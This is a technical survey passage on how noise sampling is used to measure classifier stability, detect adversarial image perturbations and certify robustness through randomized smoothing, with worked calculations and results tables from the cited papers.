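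Combining measures has barely improved the detection of ordinary mistakes. When Kalita and Singh added their two stability measures to softmax confidence and the logit gap, the AUROC for detecting errors on clean images changed by 0.001. On images with added noise, where the networks were badly overconfident, the AUROC rose by 0.13 when they fitted the combination to labelled examples of the same kind of noise, but by 0.009 when they fitted it to clean images only.

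## Sampling noise around an input to test the decision

Anyone who can run a classifier can add noise to an input and check whether the predicted class changes. This test requires no gradients or labelled examples, and researchers have used it both to look for fragile inputs and to detect attacks. The *noise stability* of an input is the share of its noisy copies that the classifier assigns to the same class as the input. This share depends on the noise scale σ, so a stability figure is hard to interpret without σ.

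### How many copies to make

In *Persistent Classification*, Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues (2024) estimate an input's stability by classifying N noisy copies of it and dividing the number that keep the original class by N. If 70 out of 100 copies keep it, the true stability is probably between 61% and 79%.

If none of the 100 copies changes class, the true flip rate can still be about 3%. At a flip rate of 2.95%, each copy keeps its class with probability 0.9705, so all 100 keep it with probability 0.9705¹⁰⁰, or 5%. This result therefore rules out only rates above 2.95%, at 95% confidence. For N copies without a flip, the limit is roughly 3/N, so it takes about 3,000 copies to show that the flip rate is below 0.1%.

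The implied distance to the decision boundary depends on the boundary's shape. If the boundary is flat, a flip rate below 3% means it is at least 1.89σ away, or 0.19 when σ is 0.1. With 10,000 copies and no flips, this minimum distance rises only to 0.34.

### How much noise to add

Very weak noise leaves almost every input's class unchanged, and very strong noise obscures the image, so neither helps distinguish one input from another. Bell and colleagues therefore fix a stability level γ rather than the noise scale σ. The *γ-persistence* of an input is the largest σ such that at least a share γ of its noisy copies keep its class at every smaller noise scale. To find it, they start with one noise scale that is too small and one that is too large, and repeatedly halve the interval between them.

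They set γ at 0.7, a choice they describe as arbitrary, and got similar results with 0.8 and 0.9. Values close to 1 require many samples because copies that change class become rare.

On an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units, ordinary images had an average 0.7-persistence of 0.65, well below the 4.6 expected if the boundary were flat. For a flat boundary, 0.7-persistence is 1.91 times the distance d to it. Attacks on the same network needed an average root-mean-square change of 0.086 per pixel, a Euclidean length of 2.4, and using that length as d gives 4.6.

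The attacks may have overshot, which would explain part of the difference. But noise with σ = 0.65 moves an MNIST image a distance of about 18, and we have little reason to expect a single flat boundary over that distance. Persistence therefore describes a wide neighbourhood of the input, and we can't convert it into the distance to the nearest boundary.

Bell and colleagues also plot the share of noisy copies in each class as σ grows. In one example, an attack made the ImageNet network VGG16 classify a goldfinch as an indigo bunting, another bird. Around the original picture, "goldfinch" remained the most common class over a wide range of σ. Around the altered picture, the share of "indigo bunting" soon collapsed, "goldfinch" came back for a short range of σ, and then other classes took over. In some of their other examples the original class never came back, so a change of class under moderate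 noise can reveal an attack but doesn't always identify the correct class.

### Clean inputs and attacked inputs

Noise is a poor test of whether a clean input is open to attack, because random changes rarely point in the few directions in which the boundary is close. A slight bend in the boundary makes the test even weaker. Suppose the boundary is 0.1 from a CIFAR-10 image and σ is also 0.1. If the boundary is flat, 16% of the copies cross it. Now suppose it bends away from the image in every direction with a radius of curvature of 20. The noise moves each copy about 5.5 sideways, and over that distance the boundary recedes by 5.5²/40, or about 0.77. A copy then has to travel 0.87 along the normal instead of 0.1, and practically none do. An attacker still needs a change of only 0.1. (Ford and colleagues' measurements were mostly close to the flat prediction, so many real boundaries probably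 bend less than this.)

Noise is better for detecting whether someone has already attacked an input. An attack that minimizes the change to the input stops as soon as the class changes, which leaves the altered input just across the boundary. Let the *overshoot* t be its distance past the boundary. If the boundary is flat, a noisy copy falls on the original side with probability Φ(−t/σ).

| Overshoot t | Noisy copies that return |
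|---|---|
| 0.1σ | 46% |
| 0.5σ | 31% |
| σ | 16% |
| 2σ | 2.3% |
| 3σ | 0.13% |

With noise of σ = 0.03, a clean image 0.1 from the boundary changes class in 0.04% of its noisy copies. An attacked image 0.003 past the boundary changes class in 46% of its copies, and the chance that ten copies all keep its class is 0.2%. But if the attacker pushes the image 0.1 past the boundary, it changes class as rarely as the clean image. The total change then has a length of 0.2, which is less than one 8-bit step per pixel value if spread evenly over the image.

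A boundary that curves away from a clean image is harder for noise to reach, but it curves toward an attacked image on the other side, so noise more easily carries that image back across. With noise of σ = 0.03 and an attacked image 0.03 past the boundary, 16% of its noisy copies cross back if the boundary is flat. If the boundary has a radius of curvature of 20, it is about 0.07 closer at the sideways distance the noise covers, and about 90% cross back.

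Bell and colleagues found signs of such a bend. Persistence dropped sharply where the straight line from the goldfinch to its altered version crossed the boundary, whereas points at equal distances on either side of a flat boundary would be equally persistent. The table gives average 0.7-persistence for ordinary and attacked images on several networks.

| Network | Ordinary images | Attacked images |
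|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one layer, strong weight penalty | 1.92 | 12.22 |
| MNIST, two hidden layers of 100 units | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| MNIST, convolutional, 256 channels | 0.83 | 0.09 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 0.0155 | 0.0049 |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 0.0146 | 0.0011 |

(The ImageNet averages are far below the noise scales in the goldfinch example, perhaps because the pixel values were scaled differently, so only the ratios between the columns are safe to compare.)

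In the simplest network, attacked images are more persistent than natural ones. Bell and colleagues explain that fooling this network took such large changes that the resulting images were often more stable than natural ones. A detector that treats instability as a sign of attack would therefore be more likely to flag the natural images than the attacked ones.

### Voting over a region

Cao and Gong (2017) proposed classifying an input by the majority class among random points in a small cube around it. The method aims to correct the classifier's answer, not just flag the input. He, Li and Song (2018), in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, tested this vote with 100 points per image, using a cube that extended 0.3 in each direction for MNIST and 0.02 for CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy on 100 test images from each dataset.

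| Images | MNIST, no vote | MNIST, vote | CIFAR-10, no vote | CIFAR-10, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99% | 99% | 96% | 93% |
| Smallest change found | 0% | 95% | 0% | 71% |
| One-step attack | 9% | 16% | 17% | 16% |
| Change chosen to survive noise | 0% | 1% | 0% | 5% |

The vote recovers most images that an attack has moved only just across the boundary, and on MNIST it succeeded almost every time. This is evidence that the boundary is curved. If it were flat, slightly fewer than half of the sampled points would land on the original side, so the vote would succeed only by chance, about half the time at best.

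The one-step attack defeats the vote even though it wasn't designed to, because it always changes the input by the maximum amount allowed and often ends well beyond the boundary. On an adversarially trained MNIST network, voting cut accuracy on one-step attacks from 94% to 54%. That fits Ford and colleagues' finding that such a network performs poorly under large random noise.

Cao and Gong expected that examples robust enough to survive the vote would need much larger changes, which other methods could detect. He et al. found that the changes need not be much larger. On CIFAR-10, their average Euclidean length rose from about 0.18 for the smallest changes to 0.25 for those that survive noise. The extra 0.07 is about six times the standard deviation of the cube's noise along any one direction, which is enough to keep nearly every noisy copy on the wrong side of a flat boundary.

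He and colleagues then looked farther out, measuring the distance to the boundary in 1,000 random directions around each CIFAR-10 image and 1,568 around each MNIST image. Around the adversarial examples with the smallest perturbations, the boundary was close in most directions, and the class beyond it was usually that of the original image. The boundary was farther from the noise-resistant examples, but still closer than it was to ordinary images. On MNIST, no single threshold on the minimum or median distance separated the two groups well.

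Attacked images also tended to have the same neighbouring class in most directions, whereas ordinary images had more varied neighbours. A classifier trained on the distances and neighbouring classes distinguished the noise-resistant examples from ordinary images with 90.4% accuracy. He and colleagues leave open whether a better attack could also imitate the surroundings of an ordinary image.

### Changes in the scores

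A detector can also measure how noise changes the class scores, even if the predicted class stays the same. Roth and colleagues proposed such a test in 2019. It measures how much the predicted class's lead over each other class shrinks on average under noise, and rejects the input if any lead shrinks too much.

In a linear classifier, the average change in the logit gap is zero at every input because the effects of positive and negative noise cancel. In a neural network, it comes mostly from the gap's curvature. For small noise, it is approximately σ²/2 times the sum of the gap's second derivatives with respect to each input value. If an attack has pushed the input up a narrow peak in the wrong class's lead, almost any random step reduces that lead, so its average falls sharply.

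Roth and colleagues reported that the test detected 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues later reduced that rate to 0% with an attack that always fooled the classifier. They split the detector's score into two parts: how far another class's logit exceeds the predicted class's under noise, and how far the predicted class's logit exceeds the other's without noise. The first part is abnormally large when an attack stops at the boundary, and the second is too large when an attack aims only for high confidence.

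Some inputs in the wrong class's region fall between these extremes, with ordinary confidence and stability. Tramèr and colleagues point out that in logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, both properties depend on the distance to the boundary. A misclassified input as far from the boundary as a typical clean one would pass both checks.

A detector with one source of noise caught an early version of Tramèr and colleagues' attack 17% of the time, but a detector with ten sources caught it only 10% of the time. Each added source can cause more false alarms, so the thresholds have to be looser to keep the false alarm rate fixed. An adversarially trained classifier might make the detector harder to evade, because it is harder to give an input the scores of another class on such a network, but Tramèr and colleagues did not test this.

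Hu and colleagues (2019) combined a noise check with a measure of distance. Their detector rejects an input if its class probabilities change too much under Gaussian noise or if an attack needs too many steps to change its class. They reasoned that clean images are stable under noise but easy to attack. An adversarial example just across the boundary should fail the noise check, and one deep inside the wrong region should fail the step check.

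Tramèr and colleagues found adversarial examples that passed both checks. On CIFAR-10 the classifier's accuracy fell to 0% with no attacks detected, and on ImageNet it fell below 1%. The detector fails because the wrong class's region contains points that, like ordinary images, are stable under noise but close to a boundary in the worst direction.

The implementation may have weakened this detector unnecessarily. Its step counter did not rescale the gradient, whose length can be 0.00001 or less at inputs classified with high confidence and as much as 1 at those classified with low confidence. The number of steps therefore depended heavily on confidence as well as distance. Tramèr and colleagues think a standard step count would probably have worked better.

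### A detector for medical scans

Researchers still propose detectors based on noise. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, tested one on chest X-rays, brain scans and retinal photographs. Each network gives a single probability that the patient is ill. The detector adds Gaussian noise with σ = 0.03 to the image and takes the median change in that probability over eight repeats. It flags the image if the change is larger than twice the standard deviation of the changes seen on clean images.

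Across three networks, three datasets and four attacks, the detector caught 94.8% of attacked images on average and wrongly flagged 3.0% of clean ones. These averages include only attacks that changed the class. For one network on chest X-rays, the detection rate was 86.1% with failed attacks included. Missing a failed attack is less harmful because the diagnosis is still right.

The tests favour the detector, because the attacks stopped as soon as the class changed. The best noise scale varied with the attack, as the overshoot formula predicts. For DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change, the best σ was 0.01. The other attacks made larger changes, and the best σ for them was between 0.02 and 0.05, depending on the network and dataset.

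False alarms would also matter more in a hospital than in this test. If 10 of 10,000 scans were attacked, the detector would flag about 300 clean scans and 9 or 10 attacked ones, so only about 3% of its alarms would be real.

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska argue that their method resists adaptive attacks because adversarial examples that survive noise are hard to make, but they report no test of such an attack. Eight years earlier, He et al. had made adversarial examples that survive noise for networks trained on ordinary photographs and digits. Medical networks could be harder to attack in this way, but that would need to be shown.

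### Returning to the original class

An input's original class may still matter after a detector has flagged it, since a car that rejects an altered stop sign still has to stop. In *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026) try to recover the original class with a second, directed change instead of random noise. They use the gradient to change the input so that the current class's score falls, continue until the predicted class changes, and take the new class as the original one.

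The argument again relies on a small overshoot. If δ is the smallest change that fools the network, the altered input x + δ is barely past the boundary, and removing a tiny fraction of δ restores the original class. The defender doesn't know δ, but if only two classes have high scores and the network is nearly linear around the input, the gradient points along −δ.

Random noise has to be large compared with the overshoot, while a directed search can continue until it reaches a boundary. In tests with seven attacks and three image datasets, the directed search recovered 91% to 100% of the original classes. Its rates were lowest against a one-step attack and LocalSearch, which uses no gradients. Both tend to leave the input farther from the boundary, where the gradient is a less reliable guide.

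This method doesn't detect whether an input has been attacked. On a clean image, it would also continue until the class changed, replacing a right answer with a wrong one. Morimoto et al. therefore apply it only to inputs already known to be adversarial. It can also fail if the nearest boundary leads to a third class. He et al. saw a hint of this on MNIST, where the original class was less common around their noise-resistant adversarial examples than around those with the smallest perturbations.

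### When stability adds to confidence

A stability check needs several extra runs of the network, so it should provide information that the original scores lack. Kalita and Singh worked out when it can do so for six mild changes to the input: a small rotation, higher brightness, higher contrast, Gaussian noise, a slight blur and JPEG compression. Their *consistency score* combines the share of changes that leave the predicted class the same with the average shift in confidence.

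Their theory starts from an inequality that holds for any classifier and any change to the input. If the change flips the class, then

logit gap ≤ √2 × (Euclidean length of the change in the logits).

Another class ties or overtakes the predicted class when the fall in the predicted class's logit plus the rise in the other's is at least as large as the gap between them. The shortest shift that produces a tie splits this gap equally between the two logits. With logits of 2.9, 1.1 and 0.3, the gap between the top two is 1.8. Lowering the top logit by 0.9 and raising the next by 0.9 produces a tie, and the length of this shift is 1.27, or 1.8/√2.

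Whether an input is stable therefore depends on its logits and on how each change to the input shifts them. The logits are already known from the first run, so stability can add information about errors only if these shifts tend to differ in size or direction between correctly and wrongly classified inputs with the same logits.

The two scores hardly differ on clean images, as the previous section showed with its near-chance result for shifts at similar logit gaps. Kalita and Singh confirmed the consequence in 201 evaluations. The table compares the two scores' AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones.

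| Networks | Softmax confidence | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, pretrained, with a new final layer | 0.876 | 0.819 |
| Transformers, pretrained, with a new final layer | 0.891 | 0.855 |
| Trained in full on CIFAR-10 | 0.920 | 0.904 |
| Mixed set of 13 networks | 0.865 | 0.778 |

Computing the consistency score took 8 to 15 times as long. Among answers with at least 90% confidence, where a second check would be most useful, the share of changes that kept the class did no better than chance (AUROC 0.508). Averaging the network's predictions over flipped and slightly shifted copies did beat softmax confidence on the CIFAR-10 networks, with an AUROC of 0.939. That method uses the copies to improve the prediction, not to measure how much the predictions disagree.

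With little compute, the same inequality also gives a guarantee about mild changes. For each image in an unlabelled set, one computes √2 times the largest shift in the logits under any of the six changes, then sets a threshold so that about 95% of these values are below it. A new image gets a certificate if its logit gap is above the threshold. As long as new images come from the same source as the original set, the chance that an image both gets a certificate and changes class is at most 5%.

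This limit held in all 84 runs, and on average 0.02% of images were certified and still flipped. But the threshold is so cautious that in some settings few images pass it. Transformers got certificates for 63.5% of the images in STL-10, a set of larger photographs, while convolutional networks got them for 1.2% of CIFAR-10 images. The guarantee covers the six mild changes but not changes chosen by an attacker. Guarding against those requires the proven radii of randomized smoothing.

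### Detection on fourteen networks

Testing whether an answer is stable can help more when something has corrupted the network's confidence. On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, networks' confidence exceeded their accuracy by 38 percentage points on average. For these images, checking whether the answer stayed the same after a slight blur separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the logit gap. Blurring removes part of the noise, so if the answer changes, the noise probably caused the original answer.

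Kalita and Singh predicted that this would also apply to attacks, then tested the prediction on 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They attacked 500 images per run with ten steps of projected gradient descent and measured how well several scores separated clean from attacked images.

| Score | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Consistency, Gaussian noise only | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
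| Consistency, all six changes | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Distance of features from class averages | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Shift of features under the six changes | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

The prediction held in all 42 runs at every budget, but Gaussian noise contributed little. Alone, it was only slightly better than guessing at the smallest budget, and at larger budgets attacked images looked more stable than clean ones.

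The overshoot formula explains why. An attack with a budget of 2/255 can move a CIFAR-10 image by up to 0.43, far past a boundary that is typically about 0.1 away. The noise had σ = 0.01, so even an overshoot of 0.1 would be ten times σ, and almost no noisy copy would cross back. Blur and JPEG compression are more useful here because, unlike random noise, they remove fine detail, including part of the attacker's pattern.

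The best detector in the table measures how far the six changes move the features in the network's last hidden layer. It can therefore detect a disturbance that doesn't change the final class.

Kalita and Singh ran the adaptive attack from the previous section on four of these networks. With the greatest weight on stability, the attack reached an AUROC of 0.09 at 4/255. That figure overstates the danger because it includes every attacked image, and a defender has no need to catch the 94% that kept their class.

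The same problem affects the middle setting, where the AUROC was 0.67 at both budgets. At 8/255, 14% of the attacked images kept their class. If these looked about as stable as the images in the most stable setting, the AUROC for the other 86% would be about 0.77, almost the same as the 0.76 for an attack that ignores the detector. Failed attacks could therefore explain the entire apparent drop. Settling this would require measuring detection on successful attacks alone.

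This makes Kalita and Singh's trade-off between fooling the network and staying stable more plausible, but only for the attack they tried. Roth and colleagues and Hu and colleagues had also tested their detectors against their own adaptive attacks. Both detectors held up in those tests, but their detection rates later fell to 0%.

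## From a noise vote to a guarantee: randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing classifies noisy copies of an input and returns their majority vote. A theorem gives a distance from the input within which no attacker can change that vote. Detectors that check an input's stability under noise also classify noisy copies, but they have no such guarantee.

### The smoothed classifier

Randomized smoothing starts from any classifier f, here called the base network, and builds a second classifier g from it:

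g(x) = the class c for which the probability that f(x + ε) = c is largest,

where ε is Gaussian noise of scale σ. Cao and Gong's vote over a small cube was similar but had no guarantee. Lecuyer and colleagues proved the first one, with mathematics developed for protecting private data, and Li and colleagues proved a stronger one. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, then found the largest radius that the vote's probabilities alone can guarantee.

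Suppose the base network assigns the top class to a share p of all possible noisy copies of x, and p is more than one half. The theorem states that g gives the same class to every input closer to x than

certified radius = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

If p is 90% and σ is 0.5, the radius is 0.64. At 99% it is 1.16.

If we also know that no other class gets more than a share q of the votes, the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). For p = 0.7 and q = 0.1, this gives 0.90σ instead of 0.52σ. Cohen and colleagues use the simpler formula in practice because they found that the remaining votes usually go to one other class.

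The theorem assumes nothing about the base network. The network's decision boundary can have any curvature and can lie close to the input in any number of directions, and the network's gradients can be useless.

### Why a flat boundary is the worst case

The certified radius is calculated with the same formula that Ford and colleagues used to estimate the distance to a flat boundary from the error rate in noise. Their estimate can be wrong if the boundary is curved. For the vote, the formula gives a guaranteed minimum distance, because a flat boundary is the easiest one for an attacker to exploit.

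The noisy copies form a cloud around x. An attacker who moves x by a change δ of length r moves the whole cloud by δ. The classifier assigns a share p of the original cloud to the top class, and we want the smallest share of the moved cloud that it could assign to that class.

At each point, compare the density of the moved cloud with that of the original. The ratio rises exponentially as we go forward in the direction of δ and stays the same as we go sideways. The top class therefore loses the most if its region consists of the points farthest back, behind a plane at right angles to δ, and a rival holds everything in front. Any other region with the same share of the original cloud has to include points farther forward, so it keeps more of the moved cloud. (This is an application of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about statistical tests.)

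In this worst case, the plane starts at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x, and the attack reduces that distance by r. The top class keeps a share of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, a change of length 0.3 cuts the share from 90% to 75%. The share reaches one half at a length of 0.64, the certified radius.

For a linear classifier with two classes, smoothing leaves the classifier unchanged, and the certified radius is exactly the distance to the boundary. In the linear example from the first section, A and B tied at a distance of 0.36 from the input. If these were the only classes, noise with σ = 0.2 would leave 96.4% of copies on A's side, giving a certified radius of 0.2 × Φ⁻¹(0.964), which is also 0.36.

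For other boundaries, the certified radius can be far smaller than the true one. Cohen and colleagues construct a one-dimensional case in which one class occupies a short interval and the other class occupies everything outside it. If the interval runs from −0.67σ to 0.67σ, 50.3% of the noisy copies of its midpoint fall outside, and the certified radius is only 0.007σ. But moving the input away from the midpoint puts even more copies outside, so no change can alter the vote. Someone who knows only p cannot certify more than 0.007σ here, because a flat boundary 0.007σ away would produce the same p.

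### Computing a certificate

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from samples:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 new copies and count how many get the candidate class.
3. Use the count to compute a lower bound on p that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
4. If the bound is one half or less, abstain. Otherwise return the candidate class and the radius that the bound implies.

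The second sample has to be new. The candidate was the most common class in the first sample, perhaps partly by luck, so its count there would tend to overestimate p.

When all N copies in the second sample agree, the calculation from the previous section gives a lower bound of 0.001^(1/N).

| Copies, all agreeing | Lower bound on p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.5σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.5σ |
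| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.2σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.8σ |

These are the largest radii possible for each sample size at this error level. If only 900 of 1,000 copies agree, the bound is about 0.87 and the radius is 1.1σ. Going from 10,000 copies to 100,000 takes ten times as long and adds at most 0.6σ to the radius, so larger radii require mainly more noise.

On the graphics card that Cohen and colleagues used, certifying one image took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images at that speed would take over 1,500 hours.

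Predicting a class without computing a radius is much faster. With 100 noisy copies, it took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image. The vote was right on 65% of images and abstained on 12% because no class was clearly ahead. With 10,000 copies, it was right on 69% and abstained on 1%.

### What the certificate guarantees

The certificate guarantees only that the vote is stable. An attacker may still be able to fool the base network with a change much smaller than the certified radius, so the certificate does not protect someone who uses the base network's own answers.

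A certified radius also does not guarantee that the class is right. If a network classifies 99% of the noisy copies of a frog image as "deer" at σ = 0.25, then "deer" has a certified radius of 0.58. Researchers therefore report *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that get the right class with a certified radius of at least a given size.

The guarantee also applies to images that have already been altered. If an image arrives with a certified radius of 0.5 and an attacker had changed it by less than 0.5, the vote on the original image would have been the same, so the defender doesn't need to know whether an attack took place.

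Sampling still leaves a small risk of error. At an error level of 0.001, each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being false, so we should expect no more than ten false certificates among 10,000 images. The 0.1% limit applies to each image separately, including one an attacker has picked, as long as the noise is new each time.

An attacker can also make the classifier abstain without changing which class wins the vote. A change to the input slightly shorter than the certified radius can bring the top class's share close to one half, and a finite sample of noisy copies may then show no clear winner. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius, within which the top class keeps a clear lead.

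The radius is a Euclidean length, so the guarantee is weak against attacks limited by the maximum norm. The usual limit of 8/255 allows changes of Euclidean length up to 1.74 on CIFAR-10, and even 4/255 allows up to 6.1 on ImageNet. Cohen and colleagues list certified accuracies on ImageNet for radii only up to 3.0, and only 12% of images reached that radius.

### How noise can protect against directions it rarely finds

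Smoothing uses noise far longer than the radius it certifies, so Sutton and colleagues' finding that random noise can miss nearby errors almost every time does not rule out a guarantee based on noise. At σ = 0.25, noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 14, while the largest radius that 100,000 noisy copies can certify is 0.95. The noise is always at least 14 times as long as the certified radius on CIFAR-10, and at least 100 times as long on ImageNet.

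Noise of this length does detect a close, flat boundary. If the boundary is 0.1 away and σ is 0.25, about 34% of the copies cross it, and the certified radius equals the true distance of 0.1.

If the boundary is close but curves away from the image, noisy copies can still fail to cross it. In the previous section's curved example, the boundary was 0.1 from the image, but a typical noisy copy at σ = 0.1 had to move 0.87 along the normal to cross it. If 100,000 copies all agree, the smoothed classifier has a certified radius of 0.38, although a change of 0.1 fools the base network.

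Both of these are correct. After an attacker moves the image 0.38 towards the boundary, a typical noisy copy still has to move 0.49 to cross it, nearly five times σ. The altered image is on the wrong side, but almost all its noisy copies are on the right side and outvote it. Nearby errors that take up very little of the noise cloud don't change the smoothed classifier's prediction, so smoothing works without finding them.

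### Why the base network must tolerate noise

The theorem holds for any base network, but it gives a useful radius only if the network classifies most noisy copies correctly. An ordinary network is never trained on such noisy images. At σ = 0.5, the noise moves a CIFAR-10 image an L2 distance of about 28, far from any ordinary photograph.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) compared networks trained with and without noise at this scale. Training with noise raised the share of images for which the procedure returned the right class from 8.4% to 63.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 0.4% to 56.5% on ImageNet.

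Cohen and colleagues therefore add noise of the same scale σ to the training images. They show that reducing the cross-entropy loss on these noisy copies also tends to increase the probability that the network classifies them correctly, and the vote depends on this probability.

Later work often leaves the classifier unchanged and uses another network to remove the noise from each copy before classification, a method called *denoised smoothing*. Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model as the denoiser, which is a type of image generator that learns to turn noise into pictures. The theorem still applies in full because the denoiser and the classifier together can be treated as the base network.

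*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports ImageNet results for this approach. At σ = 0.5, its certified accuracy at radius 1.0 was 52.4%, compared with 37% for the 2019 method. The denoiser had 552 million weights and the classifier 305 million, so some of the gain probably comes from larger networks.

### Larger radii cost accuracy

More noise allows a larger radius for the same p, but it also destroys more of the image. The table shows the certified accuracy that Cohen and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10. The radius 0 column gives the accuracy of the vote on unaltered images.

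| Noise scale σ | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 32% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.0 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 28% | 22% | 14% |

The limit of 3.8σ causes the sudden drops to zero. At σ = 0.25, no image can get a radius above 0.95 from 100,000 copies, however robust the vote really is.

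At radius 0.5, the best certified accuracy is 43%. Under attacks of that length, the accuracy of Paiton and colleagues' ordinary network fell to zero, while their adversarially trained network kept 65%. The 65% can't be compared directly with the certified figure, because a stronger attack of the same length could lower it. The 43% is the minimum accuracy of the vote under any attack of that length, apart from a small sampling error, so its true accuracy under attack may be higher.

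Larger images tolerate more noise. A network can halve the noise by first averaging each block of four neighbouring pixels, so doubling an image's width and height allows twice the σ and twice the certified radius. The radius stays the same relative to the image, because enlarging a pattern in the same way also doubles its Euclidean length.

### A noise scale for each image

Some images keep their class under heavy noise and others lose it under light noise, so a single σ suits few of them well. But choosing σ separately for each image can invalidate the theorem, which assumes the same σ for the original image and the attacked one. If the attacker's change to the image also changed the chosen σ, the vote at the new σ could go to a different class.

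Sun and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds if σ stays constant within the certified radius. They use smoothing twice to ensure this. A first noise vote chooses σ from a short list and certifies a radius within which that choice can't change. A second vote, with the chosen σ, certifies the class. The final radius is the smaller of the two.

Each stage gets half of the allowed error, so the whole certificate still fails with probability at most 0.1%. With 10,000 agreeing copies, halving the error level reduces the largest possible radius only slightly, from 3.20σ to 3.17σ.

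The table compares certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 copies per vote. All rows use denoised smoothing. Multiscale, by Jeong and Shin, also varies σ between images, but always uses the largest σ at which it can certify the image.

| Method | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 35.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 38.2% | 19.5% | 0% |
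| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 25.2% | 14.5% | 7.3% |
| Multiscale | 76.5% | 39.2% | 28.5% | 16.0% | 7.9% |
| Two-stage | 70.5% | 45.3% | 34.2% | 17.8% | 8.8% |

The two-stage method beats Multiscale at every radius shown except 0, and it beats a fixed σ of 1.0 everywhere. A fixed σ of 0.5 does better than the two-stage method at each of these radii up to 1.25, even without the extra training the two-stage classifier received, although Sun and colleagues present their method as overcoming the limits of a fixed scale. The method is therefore most useful for certifying over a wide range of radii. The two-stage method took 22.6 seconds per image, compared with 14.1 for a single vote.

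### Different noise for different pixels

The noise can also vary within an image, for example with less noise on pixels that matter more to the classifier. Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025) prove a guarantee for this case in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* by rescaling the inputs. When the noise on each value is multiplied by its own factor, they divide the matching entry of the attacker's change by that factor and then apply the usual theorem.

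The certified region is then a stretched ball. Suppose two input values have factors 0.5 and 2, and the usual formula gives a radius of 1. An attacker can change the second value alone by up to 2 without affecting the vote, but the first alone by only 0.5. A guarantee that holds in every direction therefore has a radius of only 0.5. In general, this radius is the usual one times the smallest factor.

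Hong and colleagues report that certified accuracy rises by up to 182.6% at large radii. In the comparison by Lin and colleagues, their method reaches 74.0% on CIFAR-10 at radius 1.0, while uniform noise reaches 21.8%. This gain is surprisingly large. With 100,000 copies, certifying a ball of radius 1.0 requires a noise scale of at least 0.26 on every pixel value. Uniform noise of about that strength gave only 25% certified accuracy at radius 0.75 in the 2019 tests.

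Two details determine whether these figures are comparable with the others: whether the radius describes a ball or the larger, stretched region, and how the method chooses the noise. The method can shift the noise's average away from zero, and the formula for the radius does not account for this shift. A network that picks a helpful shift for each image could make almost any image easy to classify, but the guarantee would then hold only if an attacker could not change the shift. Hong and colleagues offer a proof that their method is sound when the noise depends on the image. Given the size of the claimed gain, an independent check of that proof would be worthwhile.

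### Cheaper certificates with the same guarantee

One way to save time is to stop sampling early if the first few thousand copies are enough to determine the radius. Stopping whenever the result looks good would bias an ordinary confidence bound, so Voracek uses *confidence sequences*, which are bounds that remain valid no matter when sampling stops.

In the tests by Lin and colleagues, this took 1.2 seconds per CIFAR-10 image instead of 9.8, and 24.9 seconds per ImageNet image instead of 123.5. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 fell from 41.4% to 40.9% on CIFAR-10 and rose from 45.4% to 45.6% on ImageNet, and each image still gets its own guarantee.

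### Guarantees that hold on average

Guaranteeing robustness across a population of images, instead of for each image separately, can reduce computation further. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace the thousands of noisy copies with a quick test on one. A simple version approves an image if the network's top score on that copy is above a threshold. They set the threshold using a separate set of unlabelled images so that, on average, at most 5% of future inputs are approved even though an attack has changed their class.

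The threshold must allow for attacks, even though it is set using clean images. In the version that takes the least computation to calibrate, the researchers apply the smoothing theorem to the rate of false approvals itself. With σ = 0.5 and attacks of length up to 0.14, an attack can raise a rate of 2.7% to at most 5%, so they set the threshold to keep the rate on clean images below 2.7%.

On ImageNet, this test certified 56.1% of images at radius 0.14, compared with 70.1% for ordinary smoothing. Choosing the class still took 50 runs of the network, but the certificate took one run instead of 1,950, so the total fell from 2,000 to 51. In a second version, images that fail the one-run test go on to the full procedure. This version certified 72.4% of images with about 830 runs each, but it keeps the weaker guarantee because some certificates still come from the one-run test.

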